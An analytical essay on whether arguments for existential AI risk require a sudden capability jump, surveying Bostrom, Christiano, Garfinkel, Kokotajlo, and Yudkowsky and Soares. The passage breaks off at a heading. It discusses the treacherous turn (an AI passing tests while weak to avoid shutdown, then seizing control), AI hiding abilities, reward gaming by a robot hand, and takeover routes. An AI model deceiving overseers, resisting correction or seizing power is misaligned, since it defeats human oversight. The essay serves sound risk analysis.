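# Whether arguments for catastrophic AI risk need a sudden jump in capability, or gradual displacement of people is enough

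## What the question is and what counts as a discontinuity

Researchers have given several arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. The question is whether those arguments need a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, or whether it is enough for AI to gradually replace people in work, decisions, administration and the use of force. A sudden jump could let a single AI surpass all its rivals in weeks, whereas gradual replacement could take decades to produce an economy that doesn't need people.

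In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would advance. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on earlier ones. Yudkowsky expected human-like AI to become vastly superhuman in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for the gradual side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. In a newer group of arguments, called "gradual disempowerment", people lose influence as AI fills their roles, without any AI takeover.

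*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the answer affects what people should prepare for. If change is gradual, people see the danger coming and can test weaker systems first, but political and economic competition shapes the outcome and no single actor steers it. If change is very fast, people get little warning and safety methods have to work the first time, but whoever builds the first system to advance that fast would have no competitors during the process.

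### Existential catastrophe and recoverable harm

An existential catastrophe locks humanity into a bad set of futures. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) keeps extinction and collapse but replaces dystopia with permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. This change matters for arguments about displacement because disempowered people could still be numerous, healthy and well off.

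Extinction, collapse and disempowerment each have a severe but recoverable counterpart. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. People live scattered across very different places, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain why no group would survive. Societies could lose their industry, networks and governments for centuries and still rebuild, so collapse is existential only if people permanently lose the capacity to build a viable civilisation. Disempowerment is existential only if people permanently lose the power to change the rules, replace the system or take back the authority they gave to machines. Handing decisions to machines is not enough, since people often delegate while keeping that power.

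People living through a catastrophe may not be able to tell whether it is permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI and looks certain to last. If "existential catastrophe" means an event that actually destroys most of the value of humanity's future, an observer living shortly after the takeover cannot be sure one has happened, because the regime might still fall. A definition based on expected value avoids this problem, since the observer can judge the odds without waiting for the outcome. Greaves also notes that the replacement of humans by other beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient. Whether a loss of human influence counts as existential therefore depends partly on one's values.

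Some well-known forecasts use much simpler thresholds. *The Extinction Tournament*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes a contest in which subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of "catastrophe", defined as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction", defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population but might not count as catastrophes because they took decades. The five-year limit restricts catastrophes to sudden events, and neither threshold measures loss of influence, so these forecasts reveal little about gradual displacement.

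Sienicki and Sienicki make the gap explicit with some elementary probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about through AI and E any of the three existential outcomes. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The first term equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. The second term covers existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, including slow, permanent disempowerment. Anyone who estimates existential risk by counting only such catastrophes assumes that the second term is zero.

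### Four things that people call a discontinuity

The plainest meaning of "discontinuity" is a jump above trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts counts a discontinuity when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) The group measures the jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a score had risen by ten points a year and one new system added sixty, the jump would be worth six years. AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007 on a standard rating list for chess programs. The phrase "capability discontinuity" is best kept for jumps of this kind.

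Whether a change counts as a discontinuity depends on how the old trend is extended and what is plotted. AI Impacts extends trends by judgement and excludes measures that start from zero, since the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise represent infinitely many years of progress. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about which measure to use. In one illustration of Yudkowsky's view, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports progress on some benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress is constant on the correct graph, but people may not know which graph is correct until afterwards.

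Growth can also be very fast without any jump. If AI helps to build better AI, each step may come only slightly sooner than the last. AI Impacts therefore says that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to people. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also from Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to its neighbours but the slope is very steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

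"Fast takeoff" properly means a very short passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale runs from slow (decades or centuries) through moderate (months or years) to fast (minutes to days). Davidson's last step would be only moderate on that scale, which suggests how extreme the early scenarios were.

A third use of "discontinuity" concerns the gap between the leader and everyone else. A lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to dominate all others is a decisive strategic advantage, and AI Impacts thinks that gaining one arguably requires a large discontinuity. But steady growth can also produce a large lead if it is fast enough. If two developers are on the same smooth curve, six months apart, and capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is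 64 times as capable, with no departure from the trend. Whether a factor of 64 would be decisive is a separate question, as is whether the rival could copy the leader's work in time.

Another distinct gap is the one between AI systems and people. According to a reader's summary posted beneath Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the strongest agent is ahead of the next strongest, while a slow loss of control to many AI systems depends on how far those systems are ahead of humans. The gap with humans can grow large even if no AI is ahead of the others.

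Finally, society can change abruptly, through a collapse, a coup or a mass backlash, while AI capability improves steadily. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes one version, in which the expectation of a coming AI threshold sets off a social break strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI. This is similar to a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The break could prevent anyone from reaching the threshold, or it could change nothing in the end. Jedlička also allows for a revolution that interrupts a long period of gradual displacement.

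### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Christiano proposed a test based on the size of the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and likewise over eight years before two). An economy that doubles in T years grows at an annual rate of 2^(1/T) − 1, which gives the following figures.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
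|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

"Slow" is a misleading name for this, because the four-year doubling alone means growth nearly seven times as fast as the recent pace. In a study for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output since prehistory for cases where output doubled without first completing a doubling that took at most four times as long. He found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was not one of them, so it counts as a slow takeoff by this standard.

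However, the definition does not detect jumps. Christiano's arithmetic in a reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this. If world output is human output plus AI output, with human output fixed at 1 and AI output tripling every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. That is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

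If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only 1/8 of all other output, and the total has risen by about 12% over the previous four years. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output followed an unbroken exponential curve throughout. Christiano first gave fast takeoff, by his own measure, a 30% chance. He later raised that to 40–50%, mostly because of scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, while his probability for truly abrupt scenarios fell below 10%.

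Economic output can also diverge from AI capability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that Bostrom's scale measures what AI can do, while Christiano's measures what the economy produces. The two diverge if capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. Regulation could also delay deployment, and Yudkowsky adds that a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. Equally, firms and governments could adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes profoundly without a dramatic gain in capability. Gradual displacement would happen under these conditions.

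### Removing the jump from an argument

An argument needs a sudden jump if one of its later steps doesn't follow without it. Even if no jump comes, the conclusion of such an argument may still be true for other reasons. In other arguments, a jump only makes the conclusion more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that catastrophe has a 50% chance after a jump and a 10% chance without one, and that the jump itself has a 20% chance. The overall risk is then 18% (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1). Proof that no jump was coming would cut it to 10%, which would still worry most people.

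Neither a sudden jump in capability nor gradual displacement is sufficient for catastrophe by itself. An AI that became far more capable overnight might harm nobody if it pursued only the aims its developers intended, and those aims were to benefit everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki judge that accelerating capability is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. In the case of displacement, people who have handed over their work may still be able to take it back. Saying that gradual displacement is "enough" means that it leads to catastrophe without a jump, given further premises about power and permanence that need their own support.

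We can test each argument by listing its steps, removing the jump above trend, and keeping everything else, including the assumption that AI eventually becomes far more capable than people. We then check which step fails and what could replace the jump there, such as fast continuous growth, a long lead, or a social shock.

Adamczewski did something similar with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a single system could suddenly pull ahead, and then looked at arguments that don't need the jump. Some were still about misalignment, an AI's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Others were about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values, risks that Adamczewski thought were rarely existential. An argument can therefore survive without the jump but support a less severe conclusion than the original.

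A replacement for a failed step also needs support. Suppose the failed step is the claim that people would have no time to correct a misaligned AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can do to monitor and restrain them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if both change smoothly, so it could replace the sudden jump in the argument. But neither quantity has an agreed scale, and a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. Anyone who relies on the gap has to show that control lags by enough to make that margin inadequate.

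## Bostrom's argument from a sudden lead

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, adds that engineers can quickly redesign digital systems even after releasing them, so AI could improve itself much faster than people can improve themselves.

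Bostrom built on this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. His argument that the first superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe runs roughly as follows.

1. People will at some point build an AI about as capable as a human being.
2. Soon afterwards that AI, or a successor, will become far more capable than any person and any rival AI.
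3. Its lead will give it a decisive strategic advantage, so that nobody can stop it from dominating the world.
4. An AI of any intelligence can have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so it will not care about human welfare unless its designers succeed in giving it that goal.
5. Almost any final goal gives a capable AI reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering (the instrumental convergence thesis).
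6. If the designers give it the wrong goal, they will not find out in time to correct it.
7. Unless they get the goal right, therefore, the AI will probably take control of the world's resources and destroy humanity or leave it permanently powerless.

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine can be very intelligent and still have goals that lead it to do something terrible. This is a response to people who think a truly intelligent machine would know better. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might understand that people want it to stop, but this would give it no reason to stop. Instrumental convergence explains why such a trivial goal would be dangerous. The AI would have reason to acquire wealth and raw materials, because they would help it make more paperclips, and to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't make any after that.

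*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, derives the AI's takeover from these two theses and the premise that a superintelligence would have the means to control everything on Earth. None of these premises is about speed, but speed matters because an AI has to acquire those means before people notice the danger and act. Steps 2, 3 and 6 cover this.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

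Bostrom describes an AI's growth with a formula, which Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance (R) is the difficulty of improving it. The system's intelligence (I) grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R.

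If R stays constant, intelligence rises linearly while human researchers supply a steady effort. Once the AI does most of the work, O grows with I. If O = kI and R is still constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 × R/k units of time. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, so that R = c/I, then dI/dt = kI²/c, and intelligence goes to infinity within a finite time. A real system would run into physical limits first. All of these curves are continuous, however fast they rise.

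"Crossover" is the point at which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement. Grace illustrates how far an ordinary company is from this point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save only 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement would arrive barely any sooner.

Bostrom expected optimization power, the effort put into improving an AI, to rise when human-level AI attracted investors. He expected it to rise again after crossover, the point where the AI itself contributes most of that effort. Meanwhile, recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, would fall or stay low. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff, as he defined those terms, was more likely than a slow one. Grace doubts that a project would reach crossover so quickly, and resolving that disagreement depends on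 evidence about AI progress.

The book also describes a scenario closer to a true jump, in which programmers lack one key insight for a long time and an AI might go straight from below human level to far above it once someone has the idea. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that this is grossly implausible, because human intelligence has many parts and AI research had advanced slowly but steadily for sixty years.

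### What the jump contributes

Adamczewski found that the assumption of a jump supports three claims in Bostrom's argument. The first is that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that people could not solve the problem of AI's goals by trial and error. The third is that an AI is likely to make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it is weak and turning against people once it is strong enough to win.

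Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the assumption at length in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thinks the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky often presuppose a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI consists for years of narrow tools that have little effect on the world. Then, within perhaps a day or a month and before any intelligence explosion, someone has a single system about as clever as a person in most respects. Garfinkel says Bostrom discusses the later leap to superintelligence extensively but never directly compares a sudden arrival of human-level AI with a gradual one.

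Garfinkel's alternative is "smooth expansion", in which AI systems can do more of the tasks that people do each year, and individual systems become more general and more independent. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it is already much better than people at most of it, and many other powerful systems exist too. AI also automates science gradually. Making better computer chips, for example, involves many different tasks, and AI would take them over bit by bit.

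Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10%, a figure he called "somewhat made up". He gave at least a one-in-three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster. If it did, he put the chance that the transition would take two years or less below 5%. These estimates depend on how far away advanced AI was in 2020. He acknowledged that if AI made human labour irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" would have happened.

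### A decisive lead without a jump

According to Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence 7*, leading technology projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. If a takeoff lasts only days, the leader finishes before the next project begins its own. Even a rival that starts slightly later could be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, because growth is accelerating.

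If progress is smooth and slow, the same lead gives much less of an advantage. In a contribution to Grace's post, Christiano argues that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology, since it is more useful on a large scale, and that the rest of the world then overtakes them. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. If the rest of the world follows the same smooth curve six months behind, and productivity rises in line with capability, then capability would have to double about 13 times in six months, or once every two weeks. That would be extraordinarily fast, but it would not require a jump.

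One reader objected that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it, for example by overpowering armies or stealing what others make. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to let it rob them. But he agreed that a very rapid and surprising change could produce a decisive advantage. Grace also argues that even a hugely capable AI might not act as one unit. If its developer sold copies to many organisations, those copies would serve different owners.

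An AI might not need a decisive advantage to do enormous harm. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An AI with this lesser advantage could act too early, fail to take over, and still kill hundreds of millions of people. Humanity could recover from that, so the argument without a decisive lead supports a weaker conclusion. An earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), describes another route, in which people gradually hand control of the economy to AI systems until those systems have a decisive advantage over humans.

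### Kokotajlo's argument for a lead in a soft takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could pull ahead even if progress were smooth. By "soft takeoff" he meant, following Christiano, growth like that of the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. At the faster pace, thirty years of progress would take between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. A project could keep its lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones. Kokotajlo concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that some project or AI would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

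In his example, the leading company is six months ahead at a crucial moment, and he equates that lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial era, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a rival discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, the leader is three years ahead. If progress then becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months to find 300. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, as many as a thirty-year lead required at the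 old pace.

A leader could manage this if every project kept all its discoveries secret, because each would then speed up through its own work. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration helps both projects equally, and the leader's head start shrinks greatly. He concludes that his original argument was wrong and that a takeoff spread across many projects tends to prevent a decisive advantage.

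This correction does not rule out a sudden winner. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also imagines a company, perhaps already under the control of its own AI, taking over a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead of the others but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo has since considered cases with several leaders. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he describes one to five companies running huge numbers of copies of a few AI systems, so that about ten minds decide almost everything.

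### The historical analogies

Kokotajlo's evidence that a thirty-year lead was enough comes mostly from comparing military forces with earlier ones. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. He estimates that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910.

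These examples make it plausible that a thirty-year lead would have been very powerful. But the German example sends a whole industrial country back in time, including its factories, army and fuel. An AI company with an equivalent lead in software would still have to obtain those things. No country actually got thirty years ahead of all the others. As Kokotajlo notes, there were always several advanced nations that kept one another in check.

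The Spanish conquests in the Americas look like a closer match, because Cortés and Pizarro each began with only a few hundred men and defeated an empire of millions. Readers of Grace's post pointed out that European diseases, hostage-taking and large numbers of local allies helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also recruit allies, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions with the AI advising one side. That is a fair reply about numbers, but it doesn't address how Spain's advantage arose. Spain and the American empires had developed separately for thousands of years, so the Aztecs and Incas faced all of that advantage at once. AI projects that share research and employees are unlikely to drift that far apart.

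The historical evidence is mixed on whether a technological leader can keep its secrets. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo argues that more secrets leak from a whole economy than from a single AI project. He also notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, yet took four more years to build its own.

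But America's monopoly on the bomb did not give it control of the world. One reader of Grace's post thought the United States could have gained control by attacking Soviet cities immediately. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world economy, and that a small group would have found domination much harder. The bomb is therefore better evidence about what a powerful state could do with a lead than about what a laboratory could.

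### Learning by trial and error

Gradual progress lets people test weaker systems first. Garfinkel expects people to see mild versions of a problem before severe ones, adjust their solutions as AI improves, and use AI tools to monitor other AI. He compares this with climate change, where decades of warning have not solved the problem but have left people much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

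He also thinks developers have to work on an AI's goals to make it useful at all, so they would not build a highly capable machine first and choose its goal later. If they reward a cleaning robot only for removing dust, it may throw away dusty valuables and tear open cushions. Nobody would want such a robot in their house, so developers would have to teach it more of what people care about before they could sell it.

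Trial and error works best for failures that users can see. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom describes how years of it could teach people the wrong lesson. He imagines AI gradually spreading through transport, industry and the military. A driverless truck crashes and a drone kills civilians, but engineers build smarter systems and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true only of weak systems. Researchers then test a more general AI in isolation, see only good behaviour, and release it.

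People might also recognise a problem but fail to solve it. One reader of Adamczewski's summary doubts that visible misalignment would be easy to fix, and notes that a slightly misaligned AI could be useful enough for people to keep using it. Another imagines decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems will help.

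Without the jump, step 6 needs the engineering and political claim that people would misread the warnings, or be unable or unwilling to act on them. If smooth growth were very fast, its speed alone could still leave people too little time to respond. If capability doubled every month, for example, it would grow about 4,000-fold while people spent a year developing a solution.

### The treacherous turn

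Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, presents the treacherous turn as Bostrom's answer to the objection that developers could test an AI before releasing it. A badly designed AI might behave well in every test to keep people from changing it or shutting it down.

The treacherous turn itself does not require a jump in capability. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains it by a threshold in the AI's power. While an AI is weak, it gets more of what it wants by cooperating and seeming friendly. Once it can take what it wants by force and resist shutdown, it no longer benefits from cooperating, so its behaviour can change suddenly even if its power grows steadily.

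The AI need not plan a betrayal from the start, either. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It is helpful and charming, and it gets better at pleasing the sponsor as it gets smarter. Then it becomes smart enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have revealed this plan, because the AI had not thought of it yet.

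The sudden jump matters to Bostrom's argument because it rules out earlier, clumsier attempts at deception. Garfinkel argues that if AI improved gradually and millions of systems were in use, some would try to deceive people and fail. Even if each attempt had a 90% chance of success, the chance that fifty independent attempts all succeeded would be about 0.5%. He mentions a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to touch the object.

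However, the calculation assumes independent attempts, and copies of the same AI would probably behave alike. A careful AI might also wait until it was almost certain to succeed, which would make failures much rarer. The robot hand example shows that training can reward a false appearance, but not that an AI would hide its goals to avoid correction.

Sotala suggests that an AI system might turn against people too early, merely to gain more independence or to prevent a more powerful AI from taking over. That would give people a warning, though it might also do great harm. Smooth progress makes it less likely that the first treacherous turn anyone sees is also the last, but it does not guarantee that people would detect a more skilful attempt later.

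### Replies to Garfinkel

In two recorded talks to an AI safety reading group, Søren Elverlin argued that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. He also complained that it is hard to tell from a spoken interview which passages Garfinkel means.

Bostrom's story about the treacherous turn gives Elverlin some support. In that story, AI is already driving trucks and flying military drones, so it matters before superintelligence arrives. But this does not explain how one system would then overtake all the others. Even if Bostrom did not assume a brain in a box, he still needed a fast takeoff or some other reason for that system's lead.

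Sammy Martin, another respondent, thought that the classic arguments were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally. He saw good reasons to expect very capable AI to speed up progress, but not to conclude from them that the change will be sudden or happen inside one system. Similarly, he thought the orthogonality thesis shows that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but that we need further evidence about how developers train AI to show that a real one would. He thought newer arguments for AI risk complete the old ones by adding these missing premises.

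Garfinkel agreed that orthogonality and instrumental convergence are correct as usually stated, but said they fall far short of establishing a high risk. He disagreed with Martin about speed. Economists have not settled whether growth will become much faster. Yudkowsky and Hanson both assumed that it would, but disagreed about whether the change would be sudden, extreme and confined to one place. Garfinkel argued that if it would not be, the classic case contains a false premise as well as a gap.

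Garfinkel did accept that the old and new arguments share the intuition that if AI systems become more powerful than people and have different goals, people will be unable to stop them, and that developers may find it hard to rule out small but important differences in those goals. He did not include a jump, or even very fast progress, in this intuition. But he was not sure that anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument. Such an argument would have to explain why developers could not find and correct the differences while AI was still weak.

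## Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that takeoff speed does not matter

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which restates the case for AI catastrophe for general readers. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. They say their argument works at any takeoff speed, whereas Bostrom's needed a fast takeoff or some substitute for it.

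The argument starts from how developers make modern AI. They set up a huge network of adjustable numbers, and a training process changes those numbers little by little until the system performs well. Developers don't write the AI's aims into it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants by giving them a taste for sex and sweet food. People later invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. An AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up wanting something that only accompanied helpfulness during training. Yudkowsky and Soares add that some of these mismatches will appear only after an AI has reflected on its own aims or built other AIs.

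Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that a sufficiently capable AI acts on whatever aims it has. They expect it to get rid of people while pursuing an unrelated goal, because of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

Finally, humanity gets no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims would leave nobody alive to learn.

The first two steps could still be true if progress were slow, although researchers would have more time to learn how to give an AI the aims they want. The claim that takeoff speed does not matter therefore depends mostly on the last step.

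### Why they still worry about a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss speed in the book's online supplement, on a page called *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* Their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They think it fairly likely that an AI will improve itself at unprecedented speed, but they expect the same outcome if it doesn't.

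Speed matters to Yudkowsky and Soares because it determines how long people have to act. They give the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Adding a little uranium can raise that number smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, a reaction at 0.99 has almost certainly died out after 1,000 generations, while one at 1.01 has produced about 21 million. Human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the moon.

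If AI has a threshold like this, nobody knows where it is. People who wait until AI is slightly better than everyone at everything may have very little time left. Bacteria that double every hour cover only half a dish an hour before they cover all of it.

The chain reaction shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, so a smooth graph of AI progress doesn't guarantee a gentle outcome. It doesn't show that AI has a threshold beyond which its effects become abrupt. The comparison with chimpanzees is also weak evidence, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede, because AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start. But the mere possibility of a threshold is a good reason to act early.

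### A single attempt on a smooth curve

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the supplement, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, called Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, called After, one or more AI systems could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to get an AI's aims right Before, and their methods then have to keep working After, in conditions where nobody could safely test them.

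This doesn't require a jump in capability. Suppose a company builds a new AI every year, and each scores 10 points more than the last on a perfect measure of capability. People can defeat a takeover attempt by any AI that scores below 75. The first seven generations score from 10 to 70. The company finds and corrects faults in each, and arrives at a safety method that works well. The eighth scores 80. This step is the same size as the others, but a serious failure would now be permanent, and the company has no test results from any AI above 75.

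Smaller steps would not solve this problem. If each generation gained only one point, the company would have 74 sets of results by the time it reached the line, but all of them would come from AIs below it. The claim that there is no second attempt therefore depends only on there being a point of no return. A jump makes the problem worse by widening the gap between the last safe test and the first dangerous system. If capability rose from 30 to 80 in one step, the company would be relying on tests of an AI less than half as capable as the new one.

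How much the company can learn from the earlier tests depends on why an AI might fail. If it fails because it misunderstands instructions, and this problem changes gradually with capability, the company can extrapolate from seven generations to the next. The company learns much less if an AI behaves well only because it cannot yet win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. In the extreme case, trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs are equally likely to pass every test, so passing is no evidence that an AI is trustworthy.

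Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it is powerful enough to take over with making a colleague, Bob, mock dictator of a town to see how he would rule a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still stop him. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that AI development would involve many Bobs in increasingly powerful jobs. For the danger to stay hidden, an early model would have to want power, identify with later models, and wait for one of them to act. Barak thinks it much more likely that bad tendencies would grow from one generation to the next and cause visible failures. If people still lost control, he wrote, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

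This is a good reason to expect some warnings, perhaps including a premature takeover attempt of the kind Sotala describes. But a later model might be the first to think of a takeover, like Bostrom's AI that wanted to please its sponsor, without earlier models having been part of any long conspiracy. Developers could then have corrected every failure they saw without ever having seen a model consider a takeover.

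### Space probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky defended the single-attempt argument at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in 2026. One of his examples is Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but tests on Earth could not reproduce those conditions exactly.

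Yudkowsky and Soares also use the Viking 1 lander to answer the suggestion that developers could correct an AI after releasing it. In 1982 engineers sent the lander a software update by radio to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. Similarly, an error that made an AI resist changes would prevent developers from fixing that error.

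The fall of France in 1940 is the closest match to a smooth curve. France had built the Maginot Line, a huge system of fortifications, from the lessons of the First World War. Its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to move troops there. The Germans came through faster than that. They arrived one battalion after another, but France could not study the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next one appeared.

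These cases show that a gradual process can allow only one attempt, and that testing and experience may not be enough. But they don't show that a single attempt is almost sure to fail. Yudkowsky says that space probes succeed more often than they fail. His pessimism about AI also depends on the claim that researchers understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood spaceflight. Space probes are also an imperfect comparison because a launch takes a craft from the laboratory into space all at once, whereas companies can release AI in stages.

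### Collier's objection

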